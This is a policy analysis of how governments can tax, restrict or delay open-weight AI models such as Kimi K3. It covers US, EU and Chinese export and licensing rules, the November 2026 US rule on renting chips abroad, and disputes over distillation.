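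Growiec and colleagues put more weight on hardware, because producing anything takes both physical machines and instructions for them. When AI makes good instructions plentiful, the owners of the scarce machines can claim most of the income. They conclude that once AI can do every essential task, the only lasting way to reduce inequality is to spread the ownership of chips, robots and other capital, or the income from them. Publishing weights strengthens this argument, because the model becomes free but people still have to pay for the chips.

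The two papers agree more than they first appear to. Korinek and Lockwood also favour heavy taxes on rents, meaning returns above what makes an investment worthwhile. If a server costs $18 an hour to own and earns $285 an hour during a shortage, most of its earnings are rent. Taxing that rent would discourage less investment than taxing every chip. But the hope of such returns is part of what attracts investors, and a tax office can't easily tell rent from a reward for risk.

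| Policy | Who pays if closed companies sell the models | Who pays if businesses run published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | A signatory with enormous profits | Probably nobody |
| Extra tax on AI companies' profits | The developers | Profitable hosts, but not businesses that serve themselves |
| Public stakes | The companies' shareholders | The same shareholders, but the stakes are worth less |
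| Token tax on consumers | Consumers | Consumers who buy from a host |
| Tax on computing | Owners and users of data centres | The same, unless the work moves abroad |
| General consumption tax | Everyone who spends | Everyone who spends |

A country with few chips has fewer options. If its businesses run K3 on servers in another country, they no longer pay a foreign developer for the model, but the income from the hardware still goes abroad, where it is hard to tax. The country can still tax what its own people buy.

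## Whether governments can stop weights from being published or used

A business that runs Kimi K3 on its own servers is hard to stop for much the same reasons that it is hard to tax. Governments can prevent their own companies from publishing a model and can make most businesses stop using one, but they have no good way to take a published model from someone determined to keep it. By early December 2026, none of the United States, the European Union and China had banned open weights, but all three had rules or proposals that could affect the next large release.

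### Four acts a law can reach

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after a developer loses control of its weights, but only at the right chokepoints. A law could apply to any of four acts:

| Act | Whom the law addresses | How officials could enforce it | What gets past them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing | Developers | Licences, tests and penalties before release | Foreign releases, leaks and theft |
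| Hosting | Cloud companies and sites that share models | Removal orders and fines | Foreign hosts and file-sharing networks |
| Downloading | Anyone with an internet connection | Blocked websites, searches and prosecutions | Encrypted transfers and disks sent by post |
| Commercial use | Businesses and public agencies | Contract terms and audits | Renamed or adapted copies |

Publishing is the easiest stage to control because few companies can train a model near the frontier, and officials know who they are. Governments can also act before any copies exist. But they get only one chance to stop each model's release, and they can stop only the developers they can reach.

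Hosting involves more companies, though still a manageable number. The Manhattan Institute names Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks among those that can serve public weights. Under a US order, they would probably remove a model from their services within days. Disguised copies are harder to find, because software recognises an exact copy of a file by its digital fingerprint, and even slight retraining changes the fingerprint.

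A ban on downloading would apply to millions of people. K3's 1.56 terabytes take about 35 hours to download at 100 megabits a second. An internet provider might notice that much traffic, but it couldn't easily tell an encrypted model from a company's backup. A 10-gigabyte model, small enough to run on a laptop, takes about 13 minutes at the same speed. If Congress made downloading a crime, as some bills criticised in AI Frontiers would, the police would mostly find offenders while investigating something else.

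Large companies usually obey rules on commercial use if they know which models they are running. In a report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee warn that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. For example, someone who writes code with Cursor may be using a model derived from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 without knowing it. The committees compare this to Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress spent $5 billion to remove. They expect copies of a model to be much harder to trace than equipment, and say replacing a model can take months.

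### What free-speech law adds in the United States

An American ban on publishing weights would probably face a First Amendment challenge on free speech grounds. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway.

The closest precedents come from software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption, a federal appeals court ruled that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The argument is weaker for weights, since people can't learn what K3's developers think by reading its 2.8 trillion numbers. Even if weights are speech, the government can restrict what software does more easily than what it expresses. In 2001, another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked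 DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function and didn't burden much more speech than necessary.

By that standard, a ban on models that have, in tests, given substantial help with biological weapons would be easier to defend than a ban on every large model. Requiring a licence before publication is riskier for the government, because American courts distrust systems that require an official to approve speech in advance. When they have allowed such systems, they have generally insisted on clear criteria, a short deadline and quick access to a judge. If weights count as speech, courts would probably strike down an open-ended safety review.

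A Chinese company operating abroad can't claim First Amendment rights, but Americans who want to use its model might be able to. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people notify the post office before they could receive "communist political propaganda" from abroad. In 2025 it upheld a law that barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing TikTok while a Chinese company controlled it, relying on the government's concern about the data TikTok collected. That concern applies to an app that sends users' requests to China, but much less to weights on an American server, which by themselves send nothing to their developer.

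Free-speech law constrains the US government least when it decides what its own agencies buy, which is also where the government has gone furthest.

### What Washington has tried

The first US controls on exporting weights exempted published weights. Under a January 2025 rule, described in Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, developers could not send the weights of their most powerful closed models to countries such as China and Russia. In most of the world, only companies based in a small group of trusted countries could store these weights, and only in highly secure data centres.

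The exemption made practical sense because an export licence can't control who gets a file that anyone can download. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* points out that the rule covered models trained abroad on US-controlled hardware unless their developers published them. This gave foreign developers an odd incentive to release their weights to everyone, since doing so freed the models from American control. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply.

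In June 2026, the U.S. Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic, Shivam reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations describes this as the first time the government treated a frontier model itself, and not just the chips it runs on, as a controlled item. The government later lifted the controls. Anthropic could not have complied if it had published the models' weights.

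K3 set off a dispute over Chinese models the next month. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had evidence that Moonshot had improperly used American models to build it, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Shepard and Eastland, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*, report that Beijing promised to retaliate against any penalties. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought the administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American companies need permission to supply. But Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the administration had listed none of them over distillation.

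Such a listing would have had little effect on people who use the models. The Entity List restricts what American companies send to a foreign firm, but it doesn't stop Americans from downloading what that firm publishes. Z.ai was already on the list when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in.

Financial sanctions could do more, because K3's licence requires larger hosts to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot. If sanctions barred Americans from dealing with Moonshot, large American hosts would probably have no lawful way to get that agreement. Businesses that run K3 only for their own staff would be much less affected.

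Since then, the US government has mostly chosen milder measures. The White House's August testing framework reportedly excludes open models. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which advanced in Congress on 1 September, contains no bans. Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* reports that the bill promotes American open models and requires regular public warnings about those from "foreign adversaries". The newspaper, which is affiliated with the Chinese state, calls this a double standard.

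The House committees went further in their report of 20 November. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, they want the government to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. A Department of Homeland Security order already keeps DeepSeek's technology out of civilian agencies. Under these measures, an ordinary business could still run K3.

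Others would set conditions instead of banning models by country. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) suggests that the US could require every model, American or Chinese, to pass tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks before entering its market. CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) also puts testing first. The Atlantic Council prefers enforcement of existing laws against fraudulent accounts and trade-secret theft. A market-access rule would work well against companies that host or sell models, but not against private copies.

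State laws don't prevent publication. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and requires their largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes broadly similar duties. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

A bipartisan federal draft of June 2026 would have blocked states from regulating AI development for three years. In exchange, companies that develop the most powerful models and have over $500 million in annual revenue would have faced an independent audit every six months and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports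 that one of the draft's two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, has been reworking a later bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only state laws weaker than the bill. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so her version may have better prospects in January. The AI measures closest to passing in December concern sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

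### The European Union's threshold

The EU's AI Act gives regulators more power over open weights than any American law does, though it doesn't ban them. It applies to any developer that makes a general-purpose model available in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even if the developer is abroad and charges nothing.

The Act normally requires developers to write technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open models are exempt from the first two duties. To qualify, they must release the model under a licence that lets people freely use, change and share it, and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use.

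A model loses this exemption if it poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must then test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the "systemic risk" classification with the European Commission, which can also apply it to models below the threshold.

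K3 is probably above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, so a model with 104 billion active parameters passes the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained the much smaller Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion. K3 probably wouldn't qualify as open anyway, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that require separate commercial terms for some uses.

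Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Moonshot's revenue is about $1 billion a year, so its maximum fine would be about $30 million. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. European hosts could then remove K3 from sale, but Moonshot couldn't delete copies people had already downloaded.

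A foreign developer might try to avoid the Act with a licence that forbids use in Europe. Under the Commission's guidelines, a business that then built the model into a product for the European market would take on the developer's duties. Regulators could enforce the Act against that business, but a small company could hardly carry out safety tests meant for the developer of a frontier model.

### China's draft export rules

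China already has a list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026 its Commerce Ministry and its Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 more, of which 23 concern AI. Their proposal, Announcement 48, would require a licence to export the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

- Its developer used at least 10^26 FLOP to train it.
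- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten when exported.

Core technology includes the weights, source code, architecture and methods for faster training or inference. The thresholds differ greatly in how many models they cover. ChinaTalk (2026) cites Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the compute limit, while four Chinese models exceed two trillion parameters. Chinese developers are short of computing power and often build mixture-of-experts models like K3, so parameter count identifies their largest models better than training compute does. However, a developer could avoid the parameter threshold by keeping a model just below two trillion parameters.

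The third condition could still cover a smaller model. The draft counts rankings for overall performance, specialised skills, safety, training efficiency and usage, and it doesn't specify whose rankings matter. A cheap model could therefore need a licence just because it is popular.

The draft would prohibit some exports outright. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) says these include models trained on China's "core data", its most sensitive category, and advanced agents for defence, critical infrastructure or central government systems. The draft would also ban certain technologies that write malicious code and evade detection, if they could attack such systems. This ban could greatly affect open weights if officials applied it to general models that are good at hacking. Technology for finding vulnerabilities would need a licence if it met set benchmarks.

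Developers could still publish a restricted model. The ministry says it would give open-source releases an "automatic" licence. According to Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, the ministry said developers would report the export and then proceed immediately. But China has no procedure for automatic licences for technology, and automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days. The draft would also exempt technology that is already public, which covers K3 and gives developers a reason to rush out their largest models before the rules become final.

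Putting a restricted model on servers abroad would need a licence, but using it through an API, a website or an app would not. Chinese companies that build and run their own foreign data centres might get automatic approval. Shivam reports that Colville is concerned the new paperwork could delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese developers and global cloud companies. The licence requirement would have the most effect when a foreign host wants to offer a model on or before its release day, because any host can download the weights once they are public.

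Under the part of the announcement already in force, companies have had to register exports of anything on the proposed list since 16 October, including exports already under way. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal explains in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) that this includes licensing a model's weights to someone abroad. ChinaTalk notes that the form also covers exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases. Registration is separate from a licence and mainly lets the ministry see what is being exported.

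Comments on the draft closed on 15 November. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described it as a proposal, and no final text appears to exist. In November, after registration began, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is the same size as K3 and so exceeds the parameter threshold. This suggests that the interim system isn't blocking large releases.

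The system could become stricter without new legislation. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is letting releases continue while making clear that it can stop them. Colville agrees that the priority appears to be monitoring, but warns that the ministries could later use the licences to delay or block releases. Businesses that depend on the next Chinese model would then have to wait for government approval as well as for the developer to release it.

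### Kimi K3 and a larger successor under each law

Suppose Moonshot builds a successor with six trillion parameters, 250 billion of them active, and trains it on 80 trillion tokens. The size is realistic, since Colville reports that Alibaba has promised models with five to ten trillion parameters. Training it would take

6 × 250 billion × 80 trillion = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP,

or about six times the largest Chinese run so far. The laws and drafts would treat the two models as follows:

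| Rule | Kimi K3 | The larger successor |
|---|---|---|
| US rule of January 2025, if it were still in force | Exempt, because it is public | Controlled while closed if trained on US-controlled hardware, exempt once published |
| US federal law in December 2026 | Private users may download, host and run it | The same, unless the government acts first |
| California's SB 53 | Below the threshold | Safety plans and incident reports, if Moonshot's revenue is high enough |
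| EU AI Act | Probably presumed to pose systemic risk | Presumed to pose systemic risk |
| China's draft | Exempt, because it is already public | Needs a licence, probably an automatic one, unless a prohibition applies |

None of these rules would automatically stop Moonshot from publishing the successor, even though it would probably be much more capable than K3. The American and European rules would also be hard to enforce against Moonshot, because its staff and most of its assets are probably in China. The EU could threaten its European sales, and the United States could try to cut off its supply of chips.

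The Chinese government has the most direct power, and companies can't necessarily escape it by moving abroad. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but a Chinese security review still led to the deal's reversal. ChinaTalk explains that the new draft would require export licenses for similar deals.

These thresholds all measure size, computing or rank, which are poor indicators of danger. GLM-5.3's hacking ability alarmed American officials, but the model has fewer than two trillion parameters. China's ban on attack tools is the only rule in the table that directly targets a dangerous ability, and nobody yet knows how officials would apply it to a general model.

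### What a ban achieves when copies exist abroad

A national ban works much better on some users than on others. Suppose that a share *h* of a group's use goes through hosts or businesses that obey the law, and that a share *r* of those users find another way to run the model. After the ban, the remaining use is

1 − *h* × (1 − *r*).

As a hypothetical example, if 95% of ordinary businesses' use goes through lawful channels and 5% of those users find a way around the ban, about 10% of businesses' use remains. If half of criminals' use goes through lawful channels and 90% of those users switch to a private copy or a foreign host, 95% of criminals' use remains. The ban would then stop most business use but hardly affect criminal use.

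Whether that counts as success depends on the purpose of the ban. If the government fears hidden faults or dependence on China, the businesses are the users it wants to reach. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes China's strategy as giving the weights away and selling the services around them. A rule on hosting or procurement could interrupt those sales. If the purpose is to prevent attacks, the same ban mostly fails to reach the people it is meant to stop.

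Recent break-ins at South Korean banks illustrate the difference. The House committees cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese penetration-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A rule barring banks from using Chinese models would not have stopped the attacker from using one, but it might have kept a Chinese model out of the banks' defences.

An American hosting ban would also send business abroad. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that Alibaba and a platform using Huawei chips had already adapted their hardware to run K3, so a foreign host might not need American chips. American hosts keep customer records and respond to court orders, so if suspicious users moved to a host in a country that doesn't cooperate, American police would lose evidence they can get now.

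That limited protection would cost businesses money. Many could switch from Chinese models to American open models or pay more for closed ones, and some would have to retest their products. The cost would be lower if the US government gave them a year's notice and better American alternatives existed.

R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that officials should ask whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only decides who can use it easily. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April because of its hacking ability. The House committees say that by September an American developer had found that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Mythos. By that measure, the restriction gave defenders about five months before the general public had the ability, but didn't keep it scarce after that.

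### If Washington and Beijing both restrict

Current US and Chinese plans would not create a joint limit on dangerous models. The US is considering limits on where Americans can use Chinese models, and China is considering requiring licences to export them. Under both plans, American companies could still publish their own weights, and China would probably approve most Chinese open releases automatically.

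A real joint limit would require both governments to stop their own developers from publishing models that fail an agreed test. Suppose this lengthened the lag between closed and open models from four months to ten. If the length of task that frontier models can handle doubles every four months, open models would handle tasks about 18% as long as frontier models can, instead of half as long. Defenders would have ten months instead of four, which is enough time to fix most software but too short for a project such as the US rules on DNA screening.

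France's Mistral is only slightly behind the best open developers, so if it kept publishing weights, the extra delay might be only a few months. The EU would therefore have to join. Mistral might fall further behind, though, if it could no longer learn from American and Chinese releases. Nearly all developers elsewhere would have to wait years for training costs to fall far enough.

Violations of such an agreement would be easier to detect than those of most arms control agreements, because an official release is public and the other side would see it the same day. But a single violation could be impossible to reverse, and a government could disguise one as a leak. Each side would also have a commercial reason to publish while the other held back, since developers around the world would switch to whichever open models were available.

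China may not yet see enough danger to accept those terms. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing could certainly stop releases, but that these releases have brought it international adoption, attention and investment. He doubts that fear of dissidents would change its mind, because the government already monitors the domestic internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is a more plausible trigger.

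Any agreement would apply only to future models. K3, GLM-5.3 and their thousands of possible descendants would stay in circulation, and people could keep improving them through fine-tuning and better agent software. The earlier the two governments agreed, the less capable the models already released would be.

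## Whether limits on chips and distillation can slow the next open model

Nobody can withdraw Kimi K3 now that its weights are public, but Moonshot still has to build K4. For that it needs thousands of advanced chips, and it prefers to rent American ones abroad. US companies say it also relies on answers copied from their models. A government can restrict either the chips or the copying before there are any weights to control, but this can only delay the next open model. Data centres are a better "chokepoint", to use Khawam's term, than model files because they are much harder to copy or hide.

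### What the November rule covers

Since 2022, companies have needed a US licence to ship Nvidia's H100 chips to China. Chinese companies could apparently still rent the same chips in other countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of them. On 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, introduced a rule to stop those rentals.

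The central provision, quoted in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), concerns companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in any of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre "is providing or will provide access to more than 12,000,000 'aggregate TPP'" to these companies.

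TPP stands for total processing performance. It is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Newer chips reach the limit in much smaller numbers:

| Nvidia chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The limit applies to the computing that such customers get from one data centre or from several that work as a unit. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it also covers customers from elsewhere that train or provide models for a Chinese company. If a data centre refuses to say who its customers are, BIS will presume that the supplier knows of a forbidden use.

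National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre's operator also needs a licence if it starts renting out chips it already has in a way the rule restricts. Operators already doing this when the rule took effect have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, VOA (2026) reports. BIS decides case by case, so the rule's strictness will depend heavily on how many licences it grants.

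The rule also requires a licence to ship chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is American. This applies whoever the data centre's customers are. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Asian countries.

The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported. It also formally abolishes the January 2025 controls on exporting closed models' weights (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026), so the government now relies more on controlling hardware. Since January 2026, a separate rule (Federal Register, 2026) has let BIS license some sales of H200-class chips to China, provided that shipments of each product are no more than half of what American users receive. A Chinese company might therefore get permission to buy these chips for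 use in China, even though it can no longer freely rent them abroad.

The rule may also be open to a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that its export rules didn't cover renting out computing power, and that BIS had asked Congress for a law to change this. Congress hasn't passed one. BIS now says that rentals in which a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power have been illegal since 2023.

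### How much training fits under the limit

A developer can still rent just under 12 million TPP without a licence. At 16 bits per number, that is a peak of 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. If a training run achieves 40% of the peak, a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about the size of the largest Chinese ones so far, would take

2 × 10^25 / (0.4 × 7.5 × 10^17) = 6.7 × 10^7 seconds,

or about 25 months. Using eight-bit numbers would roughly halve that. The hypothetical successor to K3 with six trillion parameters, which needs 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, would take nearly 13 years.

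A developer could try to get around this by renting smaller amounts of computing power from several data centres. This could help with work that is easy to divide, such as testing ideas or answering customers' questions, but not with a single large training run, because the centres would have to work together and would then count as one.

Moonshot seems to have wanted far more than the limit allows. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story in The Business Times, cites a report that the company abandoned a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. At Spheron's price of $46.72 an hour for eight B300s, $150 million would rent about 2,900 chips for a year, 13 times the limit.

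The rule does little to stop people from using a model that is already public. A German company can run K3 for German customers on as many chips as it likes. A shortage of chips might give Moonshot another reason to publish its weights, since other hosts could then serve the customers that Moonshot can't.

### What a stronger model's answers are worth

Distillation saves money mainly in the later stages of training, when a developer needs many examples of difficult tasks done well. The developer could pay experts to write them, or let its own model try repeatedly and keep the successes. If it collects them from a stronger model instead, it needs far fewer attempts, because that model succeeds more often.

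Suppose a developer wants 100,000 correct solutions to hard programming problems, and each attempt takes 50,000 tokens. Its own model succeeds 2% of the time, so it needs five million attempts. Those would cost about $6 million on rented eight-chip servers, if each server generates 1.9 million tokens an hour. If a rival's model succeeds half the time, the developer needs only 200,000 attempts. Those would cost about $300,000 at $30 per million output tokens, the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, plus a charge for input tokens. The rival's model may also solve problems that the developer's model never would.

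But answers from another model can't replace pre-training, the first stage of training. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation. If the average answer was 1,000 tokens, that would be about 200 billion tokens, or about 1.3% of the text Moonshot used to train Kimi K2. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that measures against distillation affect post-training and so would slow intermediate releases first. He expects limits on computing to have more effect on the large pre-training runs behind new flagship models.

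### Accusations and denials

Anthropic attributed those exchanges to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI said it had disrupted an effort to extract its models' protected reasoning, the intermediate steps it hides from users, and linked part of the effort to people associated with Moonshot. Both companies say they detect and block such activity.

In July, Michael Kratsios of the White House accused Moonshot of using Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand and distilling Claude Fable 5 to build K3, according to Stan's *White House* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, so the model's answers could have contributed only to the last stages of K3's training.

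Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. That could be true even if Moonshot also used distillation, because a new architecture can make pre-training more efficient while copied answers improve the later stages of training. In November one of Reuters' unnamed sources said Moonshot had turned to Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to distil.

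Anthropic and OpenAI can see the accounts and requests involved, but they compete with Moonshot, and outsiders can't check their evidence. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much they improved any model. Chinese developers probably did distil American models on a large scale, but nobody has shown how much of K3's ability came from distillation.

### Why GLM-5.5 is late

Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026, but hadn't done so by 26 November. A Reuters source said that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible for the delay, and that the new limits on computing could push the release from the end of the year into early 2027 or later.

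The November rule can't explain why Z.ai missed its November date. It took effect only on the 19th, and data centres already serving Chinese customers have until February to get a licence. Distillation safeguards are a more plausible cause, but the only evidence for this is one unnamed person's account.

Part of the delay may also come from the ordinary technical problems that often arise when a developer first trains a model of a new size. GLM-5.5 has about three trillion parameters, four times as many as Z.ai's existing 750-billion-parameter model. Developers with plenty of chips miss release dates too, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss in 2025.

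Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, building it on the 750-billion-parameter model. The company claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro the same month. The safeguards against distillation have therefore not stopped intermediate releases, though they may have delayed or weakened them.

The delay to Kimi K4 is a forecast. Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so K4 would normally be due around January 2027. A person familiar with the company estimated that K4 could slip to mid-2027. Moonshot expects the usual six months between releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, which may not happen if BIS grants some licences.

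The effects of limits on chips and distillation should be easier to tell apart during 2027, because Chinese developers depend on foreign chips to different degrees. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on Nvidia chips abroad, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its chips. If the chip rule is the main obstacle, Moonshot and Alibaba should fall behind Z.ai and DeepSeek after February. If distillation safeguards matter more, any developer that depended on American models' answers should slow down, including on intermediate releases.

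### What a doubled interval does to the lag

Suppose a developer's new model is three months behind the frontier when it comes out, roughly as K3 was. The lag then grows by a month every month until the next release. If the developer releases a model every six months, the lag runs from three months to nine and averages six.

If the interval doubles to a year, the result depends on what the developer does with the extra time. It might use it to make a better model that is again only three months behind. Or it might need the whole year to finish the model it had planned for the six-month mark, which would then be nine months behind on the day it came out. The last column of this table assumes that the length of task the best models can handle doubles every four months:

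| Case | Lag at release | Lag before the next release | Average lag | Task length compared with the frontier, at the average lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release every 6 months | 3 months | 9 months | 6 months | 35% |
| Release every 12 months, with a better model | 3 months | 15 months | 9 months | 21% |
| Release every 12 months, with the model planned for 6 months earlier | 9 months | 21 months | 15 months | 7% |

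In the last case, the developer would fall another six months behind with every release. Intermediate models such as K3.1 Pro would reduce the lag in all three cases.

These figures are for one developer, but the open-closed lag depends on the best open model from anyone. Suppose four equally good developers each released a model every six months, evenly staggered, and each model was three months behind at release. A new model would appear every six weeks, and the average lag would be 3.75 months. If all four slowed to one release a year but were still three months behind at release, the average would rise to 4.5 months. If each new model also came out nine months behind, it would be 10.5 months. The number of releases therefore matters much less than how far behind each model is at release.

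### Ways around the limits

Chinese developers could train on Chinese chips. Triolo thinks China still struggles to make enough of them for training, and he calls 2027 "a critical year" for showing whether systems built on them can sustain long training runs. The November rule also makes it harder to have Chinese-designed chips manufactured abroad. Chan expects the gap with leading US models to widen at first, but he thinks the move to domestic hardware could eventually make Chinese developers less vulnerable to American restrictions. The rule may therefore work best in its first few years and give Washington less influence afterwards.

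Better algorithms can also make up for missing hardware, as Z.ai claims to have shown with GLM-5.4. If the computing needed for a given ability falls tenfold every two years, as the cost of matching GPT-3 did, cutting a developer's computing to a third delays that ability by about a year, and cutting it to a tenth delays it by two. These estimates assume that the developer keeps finding improvements at the same pace with fewer chips for experiments, so the real delays could be longer. American developers benefit from better algorithms too, so the open models could stay behind theirs and still reach a dangerous level of ability.

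Moonshot has been trying to rent more computing in Europe, but European data centres that use American chips also need a licence to provide more than the limit. BIS may also penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). If a court found that BIS had exceeded its authority, Europe would become a better alternative, although it has relatively little AI computing capacity.

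A bigger weakness is that the rule slows only developers from embargoed countries. Meta has promised to publish Muse Spark 1.2, and if that model is close to the frontier, the lag will shrink the day it comes out, whatever happens to K4. It would also help Chinese developers, who could run it on their own chips and collect as many answers as they liked, with no account for Meta to ban. The US government can accept this if it mainly wants American models to stay ahead of Chinese ones. But giving defenders more time before dangerous abilities become public would require both chip controls and some limit on what American and European companies publish.

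### The risk to cooperation on safety

Limits on chips and distillation could make a joint agreement with China harder to reach. Beijing has already threatened to retaliate over K3. Z.ai spent weeks on safety tests for GLM-5.3, but a Chinese developer under pressure to catch up has less reason to do so. Nvidia's chief executive, whose company has a commercial interest in selling more chips, thinks the United States should embrace Chinese AI instead of banning it.

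The licences might also give Washington something to trade. Because BIS decides each application separately, it could approve more computing for developers that let outsiders test their models before publishing the weights. American testers would then get the early access they now lack. The offer would matter most to Moonshot, which depends heavily on rented chips, and would matter less as Chinese chips improved.
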